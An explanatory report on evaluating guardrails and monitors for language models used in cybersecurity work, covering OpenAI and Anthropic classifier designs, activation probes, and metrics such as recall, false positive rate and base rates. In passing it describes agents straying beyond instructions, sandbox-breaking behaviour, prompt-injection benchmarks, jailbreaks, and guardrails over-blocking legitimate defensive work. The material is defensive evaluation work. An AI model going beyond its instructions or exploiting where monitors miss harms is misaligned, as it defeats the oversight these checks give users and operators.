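# Testing guardrails on language model outputs in cybersecurity: how to tell whether a filter catches unsafe or wrong answers

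## What does a guardrail do in a system that answers security questions?

A guardrail is a component, separate from a language model, that inspects the model's inputs or outputs and blocks, reroutes or flags anything that breaks a rule. Companies add guardrails because training alone does not reliably keep a model from giving dangerous or mistaken answers. Both kinds of answer matter in cybersecurity, where teams use language models to read logs, analyse malicious software (malware), review code and look up known vulnerabilities. Much of what these teams ask about would also interest an attacker.

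Testing a guardrail means counting its misses, which are unsafe or wrong items it lets through, and its false blocks, which are acceptable items it stops. Both counts depend on where it sits in the system and how the system uses the guardrail's verdict.

### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose an analyst at a hospital finds an unfamiliar program on a colleague's laptop. She pastes its code into the hospital's security assistant and asks what the program does.

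The assistant assembles a prompt from her question and the pasted code, usually along with the operator's standing instructions, earlier messages and any files or search results it has fetched. An input guardrail reads this prompt before the main model does. If it flags nothing, the main model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and an output guardrail reads that answer, either whole or in pieces as it appears. Many assistants can also act by having the model write a tool call, a structured instruction to run a command or edit a file, which other software carries out. An output guardrail has to read a tool call before that software executes it, because blocking text afterwards can't undo an action such as deleting a file.

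If no guardrail is triggered, the analyst gets her explanation. If one is, the system can block the answer and show a notice instead, or send the request to another model, usually a less capable one. It can also just flag the exchange, letting the answer through and sending a record to a reviewer. Testers have to decide in advance which of these outcomes count as a catch, because an unsafe answer that is only flagged still reaches the user.

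Holding back the whole answer until the guardrail has finished checking it is the safest option but also the slowest. Most chat products stream the answer as the model writes it, so a block can arrive when half the text is already on the screen. Some monitors run while the model works and interrupt it when they find a problem. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses one to catch agents that stray outside the user's instructions. It acknowledges in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its most capable public model line, that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

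### Unsafe answers and wrong answers

Output guardrails have two jobs. They are meant to stop answers that would help somebody carry out an attack, such as working code for breaking into a hospital's network, and to stop answers that are wrong. A model may propose a patch that closes one hole and opens another, or cite a vulnerability number that does not exist. These numbers have a fixed format (the letters CVE, a year and a serial number), so an invented one looks like a real one, and an analyst may spend an afternoon looking for it. In this report, a checker is a guardrail for wrong answers.

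Catching unsafe answers and catching wrong ones require different evidence. A guardrail needs a policy that defines what is unsafe, while a correctness checker needs a way to verify facts, such as the public catalogue of vulnerabilities or a test that runs the patched code. Accurate attack instructions pass every check for correctness, and an invented CVE number is wrong but doesn't help an attacker, so a good score on one job is no evidence about the other. The OpenAI and Anthropic designs described below are meant to prevent misuse, so a security team that worries about bad patches has to add its own checker.

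### A block is not a refusal

The main model can also decline a request itself, because developers train models to decline certain requests. This is called a refusal, while a block comes from the guardrail. The analyst may not notice the difference, since either way she has no explanation of her program, but refusals and blocks have different causes and remedies.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the model's release, lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection as separate layers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, the guardrails around an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, can block legitimate defensive work, and a form of access called Daybreak Blue removes them. To reduce the model's own refusals on some sensitive security tasks, OpenAI trained another model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. The separation matters because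 an operator can lift a block by changing a setting, whereas a refusal is trained into the model. That contrast has since weakened a little, because OpenAI trained Astra with an additional, stricter refusal boundary that it switches on for accounts it rates as higher risk.

What OpenAI calls a safe completion falls between a full answer and a refusal. The model helps as far as it can and leaves out the risky part. A test script that searches for stock apologies would score many safe completions as ordinary answers.

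Companies do not always distinguish between a model's refusal and a classifier's block. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls some of its classifiers' blocks "refusals" in its help pages and in a company announcement about flagged requests that the developer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog. Anyone who compares published refusal rates has to find out whether they count refusals by the model, blocks by a classifier, or both.

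### What guardrails are made of

Most guardrails are built from four kinds of component, often in combination. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates, and actual times vary with hardware and text length.

| Kind | What it reads | What it returns | Time it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and code scanners | The text or code itself | A match, often with the line and the rule | Under a millisecond for a text pattern; seconds to minutes for a scan of a large codebase |
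| Small classifier | A message or a short stretch of conversation | A score for each category | Milliseconds to tens of milliseconds |
| Guard model that reasons | The conversation and a written policy | A category or verdict, often with reasons | Often a second or more |
| Activation probe | Numbers inside the main model as it runs | A score, if need be at every token | Almost none |

A fixed rule can be as simple as a pattern that finds every CVE number in an answer so that other software can look each one up. Code scanners go further and parse a program to find known mistakes, such as a database query that includes a visitor's raw input. Rules take little compute and are predictable, and an engineer can see why one fired. But they don't account for purpose, so a rule against the word "ransomware" blocks both a news summary about ransomware and a request to write some.

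Small classifiers learn from labelled examples instead. The classifier returns a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system acts. Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe items but also stops more acceptable ones. The policy is only implicit in the labels, so changing it generally requires new labels and retraining.

When the guard model is a language model, the operator can write the policy in plain language and revise it by editing the text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, whose weights anyone can download, works this way. It produces a chain of reasoning before its verdict, and generating that reasoning token by token causes most of the delay. However, it can weigh context that a small classifier tends to lose, such as whether the code in a conversation came from the user or the model.

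Probes, which OpenAI calls activation classifiers, do not read the text at all. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In the simplest kind of probe, the score at token *t* is

*s*ₜ = σ(*w* · *h*ₜ + *b*),

where *h*ₜ is the list of activations at one layer of the model, *w* is an equally long list of weights learned from labelled examples, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The main model has already computed *h*ₜ in order to write its answer, so the probe adds one short multiplication per token. The price is dependence on a particular model. Activation patterns differ from model to model, so OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each one, and a hospital that rents a model over the internet normally cannot see the activations and so cannot build a probe.

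### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) describes a two-stage guardrail for a coding model, in which the first stage uses less compute than the second. First, a fast topic classifier checks whether prompts and answers concern cybersecurity, without judging whether they are harmful. Those that do go to a reasoning monitor similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which determines which of OpenAI's risk categories the content falls into, if any, and thus whether the user may see it.

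As an invented example, suppose the topic classifier takes 10 milliseconds, the reasoning monitor takes 2 seconds, and 3% of messages concern security. If the system holds each answer until its checks finish, the average delay is 10 + 0.03 × 2,000 = 70 milliseconds, compared with 2,000 if the reasoning monitor checked every message. This saving nearly disappears in a hospital's security assistant, where almost every message concerns security and so goes through both checks. Another weakness is that the reasoning monitor never checks security conversations that the topic classifier misses.

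In the February design, OpenAI used the monitor's verdicts to reroute some high-risk traffic to less capable models, track signals about each account that could support later enforcement, and pass signs of advanced threats to investigators. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for developers, names GPT-5.2 as the fallback model and explains that request logs record which model answered. OpenAI also wrote there that it planned to move, in most cases, from checks on accounts to checks on individual requests. This matters a lot to testers because, when a verdict attaches to an account, the treatment of one prompt can depend on earlier prompts.

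OpenAI added probes that read the model's activations to the design in July 2026. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the two larger models of that family, Sol and Terra, run with these activation classifiers in higher-risk uses. When the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the harm, the system blocks the rest of the answer. Otherwise, the answer resumes. The probe can therefore be highly sensitive, since a false alarm that the check clears only delays the answer briefly. The two-tier monitor still scans all conversations, and some of its topic classifiers now read activations as well. OpenAI kept this arrangement for Astra in September. It also gave GPT-5.6 users in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, an option to retry a prompt on a less capable model, because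 the stricter guardrails were interfering with harmless work.

### Anthropic's classifiers and the fallback model

Anthropic relies more on rerouting. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers its strongest generally available models, explains that classifiers check every user request and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. This means content that the user never typed can trigger a block. The hospital analyst might ask an innocent question and still trigger the classifier with the code she pasted in.

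When the classifiers flag a request as offensive security work, the Claude apps rerun it on an older model, Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered, and the conversation stays on the older model until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, have no fallback. The classifiers can act before the answer begins or partway through it.

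The fallback exists because the danger lies in what the strongest model can do, so a weaker model's answer is often acceptable. But the weaker model may not answer either. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* covers a related pair of models and notes that Opus 4.8 has its own safety systems, which may also block the request. A single question can therefore go through two sets of guardrails and two models trained to refuse, and a tester who keeps only the final text will not know which of the four determined the result.

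Developers whose software calls the model directly have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns status code 200, the web's code for success, along with a stated reason for stopping. A test script that checks only the status code would record the block as an answer.

Anthropic adjusts these classifiers between releases. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 in the company's early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. The drop alone doesn't show whether they are, because a guardrail blocks less both when it makes fewer false blocks and when it misses more of what it should block.

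### Dual use, and the analyst's question

Security knowledge is often dual use, meaning that both defenders and attackers can use it. The analyst's question is a mild case. Suppose the assistant explains that the program copies passwords saved in the browser, sends them to an outside server and restarts whenever the laptop does. She now knows to reset her colleague's passwords, block the server's address and look for the same program on other machines. A criminal with a copy of the program could read the same explanation to learn what it could be used for.

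A guardrail that reads only those words cannot tell the two readers apart. In a post on the safeguards of Fable 5, an earlier model, Anthropic writes that the difference in riskier work, such as authorised break-in tests, is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Companies try to get that context from outside the conversation by verifying identities and monitoring account activity over time.

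Anthropic and OpenAI classify the analyst's request slightly differently. Anthropic treats malware reverse engineering (working out what a malicious program does) as benign, but prohibits writing, improving or debugging malware. OpenAI listed malware reverse engineering, along with penetration testing, among the uses supported by its programme for verified defenders. Anthropic's classification is more generous, but its classifiers may still block the analyst because the company deliberately sets them to block some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. It calls this buffer the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

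## What do precision and recall say about a guardrail?

A guardrail with a wide safety margin, like the one Anthropic set for Fable 5, misses fewer unsafe answers but wrongly blocks more acceptable ones. To judge this tradeoff, a tester runs the guardrail on answers that people have labelled unsafe or acceptable and counts how often its decisions match the labels.

### Four outcomes and the ratios built from them

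Each verdict falls into one of four cells. By convention the unsafe answers are the "positive" class, since finding them is the guardrail's job.

| | Guardrail flags it | Guardrail lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answer | True positive (TP), a catch | False negative (FN), a miss |
| Acceptable answer | False positive (FP), a false block | True negative (TN) |

For a checker, "wrong" replaces "unsafe" and nothing else changes. From the four counts, testers compute:

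- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 answers, of which 200 are unsafe. The guardrail flags 180 of the unsafe answers and 40 of the 800 acceptable ones. Its recall is 180/200, or 90%. Its precision is 180/220, or 82%, and its false positive rate is 40/800, or 5%. People often confuse precision with the false positive rate, but the two are calculated from different totals. The 40 mistaken flags make up 18% of the 220 flags but only 5% of the 800 acceptable answers.

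F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is 0.86 in this case. It stays closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does. For example, a guardrail with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.55.

*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) reports precision, recall and F1 in this form, along with accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct. Accuracy is the easiest of these to misread. The guardrail in the example has an accuracy of 94%, but one that never flagged anything would reach 80%, or 99.9% if only one answer in 1,000 were unsafe. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns for this reason that accuracy can stay high while a predictor misses much of the risk.

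A test set with too few acceptable items causes the opposite problem, because it hides how often a guardrail blocks them. A tutorial by the software company Red Hat, *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026), includes a one-line program that blocks every prompt and scores 100% on a dataset of only risky prompts. In a milder case, *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) compared tools for detecting malicious prompts, and a baseline model had the highest accuracy, 84.8%, while flagging 43.8% of the acceptable prompts. Both figures are possible only if at least 65% of the test prompts were malicious, a higher share than a security team would see in its own traffic.

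### Moving the threshold

Lowering a guardrail's threshold reduces its misses but increases its false blocks. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) describes the two extremes for intrusion detectors, programs that watch computers for break-ins. A detector that flags everything has 100% recall and a 100% false positive rate, and one that flags nothing has 0% for both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate for all the thresholds in between.

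Testers can vary the decision threshold even when a guard model answers only "safe" or "unsafe". The model assigns a probability to each word before answering, so testers can turn those probabilities into a score and apply a threshold to it. They usually calculate the score by dividing the probability of "unsafe" by the sum of the two. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of a guard model fine-tuned for a local linguistic context, calculates its score from the probability of the first token in the verdict.

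A small change of threshold can change recall a lot. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025), replacing one detector's threshold of 0.9 with a calculated value raised its recall from 63.8% to 86.8%, while its false positive rate rose slightly.

Two guardrails are hard to compare at their default settings, since one may have higher recall only because its maker chose a lower threshold. Testers therefore often set each guardrail's threshold to give the same false positive rate, commonly 1%, and report recall at that rate. Fixing the false positive rate is useful because nearly all traffic is acceptable, so an operator can estimate the number of false blocks (about 10,000 per million answers at 1%) without knowing how many unsafe answers to expect.

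A guardrail's recall at a low false positive rate can differ greatly from its recall at the default threshold. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested a small Llama 3 model fine-tuned as a safety classifier that reasons before its verdict. At the default threshold of 0.5, the model caught 76.9% of unsafe items but also flagged 15.3% of acceptable ones. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught only 13.8% of unsafe items. With reasoning switched off, it caught 40.0% at that same rate, even though reasoning improved overall accuracy. Reasoning pushed the scores towards 0 and 1, so the model made many wrong verdicts with near certainty, and a stricter threshold could not remove them without also removing correct ones. Recall fell similarly, from 82.9% to 35.4%, for a checker that flags answers contradicting their source documents.

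These models are small and dated, so the size of the drop may not carry over to current guard models. The team also asked a larger model, QwQ-32B, to state its confidence as a number. Without reasoning, its recall at 1% averaged 10.0% with stated confidence and 30.6% with token probabilities.

The threshold also has to be chosen on different data from the data used for the final score. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested activation probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which outsiders plant instructions in the material that an agent reads. Thresholds set to give 10% false alarms on one part of the data gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the held-out test data. Gao would have missed this increase if the thresholds had been chosen on the test data.

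### Why a good guardrail can have a precision of 8%

Recall and the false positive rate each look at one class of answer, so the mix of the two classes does not affect them directly. Precision does depend on the mix. With a base rate *b*, recall *R* and false positive rate *F*,

precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

Suppose a guardrail has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and one answer in 1,000 is unsafe. A million answers then include 1,000 unsafe ones and 999,000 acceptable ones.

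| | Live traffic, 1 in 1,000 unsafe | Test set, half unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable answers | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| Catches | 900 | 900 |
| False blocks | 9,990 | 10 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 99% |

Both columns describe the same guardrail, but in live traffic more than nine out of ten of its flags are mistaken. Live traffic has so many more good answers than bad ones that flagging 1% of the good ones produces far more flags than catching 90% of the bad ones.

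*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the journal version of Axelsson's paper, describes a small computer installation that logs a million records and has two attempted intrusions a day. Each intrusion affects ten records, so Axelsson groups the log into 100,000 events of ten records each. If the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one event in 1,000, the staff get 100 false alarms and two real ones a day, a precision of about 2%. For two thirds of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate has to fall to one in 100,000. At that rate, lowering recall from 100% to 70% only reduces precision from 66% to about 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, not missed intrusions, limit how useful a detector can be.

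The traffic figures are assumptions, as Axelsson acknowledged. The claim that a security officer would soon learn to ignore such a detector is also an assumption, for which Axelsson had to rely on studies of plant operators. The arithmetic is valid even if these assumptions are wrong, and it also applies to guardrails. In the example above, perfect recall would raise precision only from 8% to 9%. To reach 50% precision, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

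A published precision figure is therefore hard to use without its base rate, including those OpenAI publishes for its own monitors. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for agents that go beyond their instructions, reports both. Its best detector, a model judge, has 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false positive rate. Its precision is about 60% on the test set, where 8.1% of cases are rogue, but would be under 2% if one case in 1,000 were rogue. A pattern-based detector in the same test had 86% recall and 8.9% precision, barely above the 8.1% expected from flagging cases at random.

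The harm from low precision depends on what happens after a flag. When OpenAI's activation classifier raises a false alarm, the user only has a short wait. But if a flag ends the answer, a false alarm keeps the hospital analyst from getting her explanation.

### Good summary scores, poor thresholds

Many published tests report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which summarises the whole curve in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe answer scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5.

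AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. A guardrail could give its highest scores to 3% of the acceptable answers, perhaps explanations of malware, and rank all the unsafe answers just below them and above everything else. Its AUROC would be 0.97. But an operator who tolerates a false positive rate of 1% would have to set the threshold among the malware explanations, above every unsafe answer, so recall would be zero.

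Real guardrails can have a high AUROC and still miss many unsafe cases at a low false positive rate. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the model card for a small classifier that detects attempts to override a model's instructions, compares two versions. The second version's AUROC is only slightly higher, at 0.998 compared with 0.987, but its recall at a 1% false positive rate is 97.5%, compared with 21.2% for the first. Gao found a probe on AgentDojo with an AUROC of 0.922 that detected none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms. Gao labelled this result poorly supported because the test had fewer than the 40 unsafe cases he had set beforehand as the minimum. But another of the monitors, with an AUROC of 0.957 on a different benchmark, caught only 64.2% of unsafe cases at its 5% threshold.

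F1 is calculated at a particular threshold, but it ignores true negatives and, because it includes precision, depends on the test set's base rate. The guardrail in the base-rate table has an F1 of 0.94 on the balanced test set and 0.15 in live traffic. A second guardrail with 99% recall and an 11% false positive rate would also score 0.94 on the balanced set, but would wrongly block about 110,000 of the million live answers, compared with 9,990 for the first.

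This matters because F1 is often the main figure reported. In a comparison made in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked guard models by their average F1 over three public datasets. An average F1 can help an operator draw up a shortlist, but choosing a guardrail requires knowing each candidate's recall at a false positive rate the operator can accept.

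### Two stages in series

OpenAI's two-tier monitor catches an unsafe answer only if the topic classifier sends it to the reasoning monitor and the reasoning monitor flags it. If the first stage sends on 90% of unsafe answers and the second flags 90% of those, the recall of the pair is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. False positive rates multiply in the same way. If the first stage sends on 5% of acceptable answers and the second flags 10% of those, the system blocks only 0.5% of acceptable answers.

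The multiplication works only if the second figure holds for the answers that reach the second stage. Suppose testers ran both stages separately on the same complete test set and each caught 90%. The pair catches 90% if both stages miss the same answers, but only 80% if they miss entirely different ones. The testers need the item-by-item results to work out the combined figure.

Even those limits no longer hold when the figures come from different test sets. A topic classifier's published recall may be measured on security conversations of every kind, most of them harmless. If the 10% it misses are routine questions about passwords, the system misses no unsafe answers as a result. If they are mostly attack requests in disguise, it could miss far more than 10% of the unsafe answers. Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, the documentation for a library that collects guardrail scores, allows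 two scores to be compared only if they share the dataset version, the labelling, the metric, the rule for setting the threshold and the test software, and multiplying scores is riskier than comparing them.

When two guardrails can each block on their own, such as one on the input and one on the output, an unsafe exchange gets through only if both miss it, but their false blocks accumulate. The same happens when a single guardrail checks a task repeatedly, such as a probe that scores every token or a monitor that reads every tool call. According to Gao, if each check has a false positive rate *p* and the checks err independently, a harmless task has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of triggering at least one of *n* checks. With a rate of 5% per check, that probability is 40% after ten checks and 64% after twenty. If the errors are not independent, the probability for ten checks can be anywhere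 from 5% (when the errors all fall on the same tasks) to 50% (when no two do). A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states whether it is per check, per answer or per task.

### How many test cases are enough?

A measured recall is an estimate, and a different sample of unsafe answers would have produced a slightly different one. Testers express this as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repeated tests. For a measured recall *r* on *n* unsafe answers, it is roughly

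*r* ± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*).

A measured recall of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way if the test included 100 unsafe answers, and about 2 points if it included 1,000. The margin depends only on the number of unsafe answers, so a test set of 10,000 answers with just 50 unsafe ones leaves a margin of about 8 points. Similarly, the margin on the false positive rate depends on the number of acceptable answers. If the true rate is 0.1%, a tester who tries 1,000 acceptable answers should expect one false block, but could easily see none or three.

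The formula fails when a guardrail makes no mistakes, because the margin shrinks to zero. The rule of three covers that case. If the true miss rate is *m*, the probability of seeing no misses in *n* independent unsafe cases is (1 − *m*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*. So a guardrail that catches all 300 unsafe cases in a test may still have a miss rate of about 1%, and showing that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 unsafe cases without a miss.

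Gao applies the same arithmetic to false alarms. A tester needs at least 59 independent acceptable cases to certify with 95% confidence that a threshold keeps the false alarm rate to 5%, or 29 cases for a rate of 10%. One of Gao's benchmarks had only 23. Gao's procedure sets no threshold with so few, because a reported rate of zero false alarms would have been meaningless.

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are independent. Test sets often contain the same request reworded or reformatted, and a guardrail that catches one version will probably catch most of the others. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of versions of each request and ρ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results. If 300 prompts are really 30 requests in ten versions each, with ρ at 0.5, they count as about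 55 independent cases, and the upper limit on the miss rate is 5.5% instead of 1%. If the versions always agree, the prompts count as 30 cases and the limit is about 10%.

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) tests whether a system notices attack instructions hidden in computer logs. Adding NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, raised recall from 25% to 94.5% (189 of 200 malicious records). Treating the records as independent gives a confidence interval of roughly 90% to 97%, so the improvement is real. But the records are base prompts wrapped in several log formats, and if many of them share a prompt, the interval should be wider. The false positive rate of 0.1% comes from a single wrongly blocked log, so the true rate could be several times higher.

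### Delay and cost per check

In the log experiment, recall improved, but median response time rose from 0.31 seconds to 14.14 because each record that passed the guardrail required three successive calls to a language model. An analyst reading one suspicious log might accept that delay, but it would be too long for a system processing thousands of records a minute.

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys guardrails against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. It defines extra delay as the average response time with the guardrail minus the average without it, and extra memory as the increase in peak use on the graphics processor. Extra delay can be negative because the main model doesn't have to answer prompts that an input guardrail blocks. Delay on acceptable prompts is therefore a fairer measure of what ordinary users experience.

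An average delay doesn't show how long the slowest checks take, so careful tests also report percentiles. Red Hat compared a rule-based guardrail with a small classifier on the same prompts. The rules had a recall of only 17% and a median delay of 14 milliseconds. The classifier had a recall of 82% and a median delay of 45 milliseconds, but its average delay was 122 milliseconds, and one check in 20 took 294 milliseconds or longer.

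Putting a fast stage first reduces computation in the same way it reduces the average delay. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), a lightweight statistical detector was used to select which prompts to send to a guard model. This cut calls to the guard model by 34% to 42% at about the same F1. The saving may be slightly overstated because the researchers reported the best of several thresholds after seeing the results.

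Reviewers' time often costs more than computing. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, the 10,890 flags in the base-rate example take about 900 hours to review, nearly all of it on acceptable answers.

### From a labelled file to a score

Free software does most of these calculations. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* takes a guardrail configuration file, ideally the same one the operator runs in production, and a file of test items. Each line of the test file holds one item, with an identifier, the text to check and the expected verdict of every guardrail under test. An item might be labeled "true" for a jailbreak detector and "false" for a detector of personal data.

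The tool runs each guardrail on each item, compares its verdict with the label, and computes precision, recall and F1. It also prints the counts of true and false positives and negatives, which the tester can use to calculate the false positive rate. A separate benchmark mode runs several models on the same items, draws their ROC curves, reports precision at chosen levels of recall, and measures delay. For guardrails that read conversations, the tester can choose between one verdict on the whole history and a new verdict after each turn.

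OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026), a guide for developers, demonstrates the tool on 21 items, and every guardrail scores 100% on every metric. For example, the jailbreak detector catches all 8 attacks and passes all 13 acceptable items. By the exact form of the rule of three, that result is still compatible with a detector that misses about 30% of attacks, or one that blocks about 20% of acceptable prompts.

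The guide then shows a program that tunes thresholds automatically. Lowering the jailbreak threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 raises recall from 75% to 100%, or from 6 of the 8 attacks to all 8. The program measures this improvement on the same 16 items it used for tuning, so a developer would need new items to confirm it. A second guardrail, which detects off-topic prompts, scores zero for both precision and recall, apparently because the example file has labels only for jailbreaks. The program then repeatedly lowers that guardrail's threshold, which can only produce more false blocks. The tool's documentation does tell users to label every item for every guardrail in the run.

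The guide also recommends roughly equal numbers of positive and negative items. This is a sensible way to measure recall without a vast test set, but it makes the reported precision far too high for live traffic. An operator should keep the recall and false positive rate from such a test and recalculate precision with a base rate estimated for live traffic.

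## Where do the test questions come from?

A guardrail's recall and false positive rate on a test predict its performance on live traffic only if the test items resemble what users will send. A guardrail that never blocks questions about holiday plans would have a false positive rate of zero on a test made of such questions, but it may still block half of a malware analyst's legitimate questions. An operator therefore needs to know what the test set contained and how the testers chose it before relying on a score.

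### Harmful, benign and borderline items

A test set for a security guardrail needs clearly harmful requests, such as asking for working ransomware or for help breaking into somebody else's network, to measure how much the guardrail misses. It also needs clearly benign requests, such as a question about what a firewall does, to check whether the guardrail hinders ordinary users. Other requests are borderline because defenders and attackers want similar things.

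Testers can easily fill the benign part of a test set with prompts that teach them very little. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which presents a defence against jailbreaks, used a language model to generate "legal and unharmful prompts", such as a request for an email asking a professor for more time on homework. A guardrail that allows such requests could still block most of a security team's work.

Suppose a guardrail flags 1% of everyday prompts and 30% of borderline ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a false positive rate of 15.5%, while a test with 19 everyday prompts for every borderline one gives about 2.5%. Because the rate depends on the mix, testers should report the two groups separately. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a study of a game in which players try to get a password out of a model, does this with 1,000 general prompts and 60 handwritten borderline ones. The benign prompts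 had to come from outside the game because all its players are attacking the model. The study recommends taking them from the protected application where possible. Sixty borderline prompts is a small sample, since by the rule of three, a guardrail that blocked none of them could still block up to 5% of such requests.

The items should also cover security teams' work, such as log analysis, malware analysis, code review and incident response. Harmless requests in all of these areas often contain hostile material. The hospital analyst pastes in a malicious program, and a colleague investigating a break-in pastes in logs full of attack traffic. Short typed questions don't test whether a guardrail can distinguish such material from the user's intentions.

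Test results can also depend on whether a request asks for information about malware or for the malware itself. Young and Moody (2026) draw this distinction in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, a review of thirteen public sets of malicious coding requests. In their own unpublished test of thirteen coding models, each model's refusal rates for the two kinds of request differed by between 4.5 and 71.8 percentage points. Some of the public sets mix the two kinds, so their averages depend partly on the proportions. These figures concern refusals, but a guardrail's score could depend on the mixture in the same way.

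An output guardrail cannot be tested on prompts alone, because it reads answers and tool calls. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, explains that agent tests usually supply tools and check whether the agent finishes its task, whereas a guardrail test needs completed, labelled conversations. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) supplies 2,180 labelled messages, each marked as a user's or an agent's turn and assigned to one of four agent roles. It also includes requests moved from one role, where they are normal, to another, where they break the rules. A guardrail that ignores the role will get some of these requests wrong.

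The test set needs 2,400 items. Four tasks, three levels of risk and two formats (chats and agent sessions) make 24 groups, and each group needs 100 items to estimate a rate near 90% to within about 6 points.

### Four places to find them

| Source | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | Users' real wording and the real mixture of requests | Rare attacks and misuse that nobody has tried yet |
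| Records of defensive work | Real tasks, with the files and logs that come with them | Harmful requests, because everybody involved is a defender |
| Cases written by experts | Fine distinctions and accurate technical detail | Large numbers, and the way non-experts ask |
| Synthetic cases from policy documents | Every written rule, including rules that people seldom break | Risks that no rule mentions, and often natural wording |

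Production traffic is the most realistic source but an inefficient one. If one answer in 1,000 is unsafe, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten unsafe answers, far too few to measure recall. Traffic that testers have already narrowed to one threat can instead contain too few benign cases. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail that its operators keep updating. The team drew test items for each new threat from real traffic and added benign cases where there were too few. They also tested the guardrail on attacks from outside their own traffic, to check that the improvements did not depend on that traffic.

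The most important benign requests come from records of defensive work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), for example, uses 2,390 prompts that students typed during a cyber defence competition. All of them are legitimate, so they can reveal false blocks but not misses.

Experts are most useful on borderline cases. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that specialists wrote prompts they expected to be benign, dual use or malicious, and described each one by a set of parameters. They then looked for prompts that had identical descriptions but that a reasonable policy might treat differently. When they found such prompts, they revised the parameters to capture the missing distinction. This takes many hours of skilled discussion, so sets made this way tend to be small.

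Some researchers start from malicious software instead of prompts. Young and Moody describe MCGTest, a set of 406 prompts whose makers used examples from technical forums and academic databases and an analysis of 21,959 malicious code repositories on GitHub. The repositories show what attackers have built, but not how they would ask a model to build it.

Synthetic generation is the quickest way to get a large set. The largest in the review, CySecBench, has 12,662 prompts. One model produced 657 malicious terms, another wrote prompts around them, and two more filtered and rephrased the results. With about 19 prompts per term, the set probably contains fewer than 12,662 independent cases. A large set can also leave gaps in coverage. When Young and Moody merged the categories of all thirteen sets, they got 22 kinds of malicious code but found little on firmware, hardware, embedded devices or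 software supply chains.

### OpenAI's mixture of real and synthetic conversations

OpenAI combined several of these sources to test GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model with the two-tier monitor. OpenAI started with production data, which reflects how people behave, and added synthetic data for situations its policy covers but that rarely occur. The items include chats and agent sessions, some with several turns.

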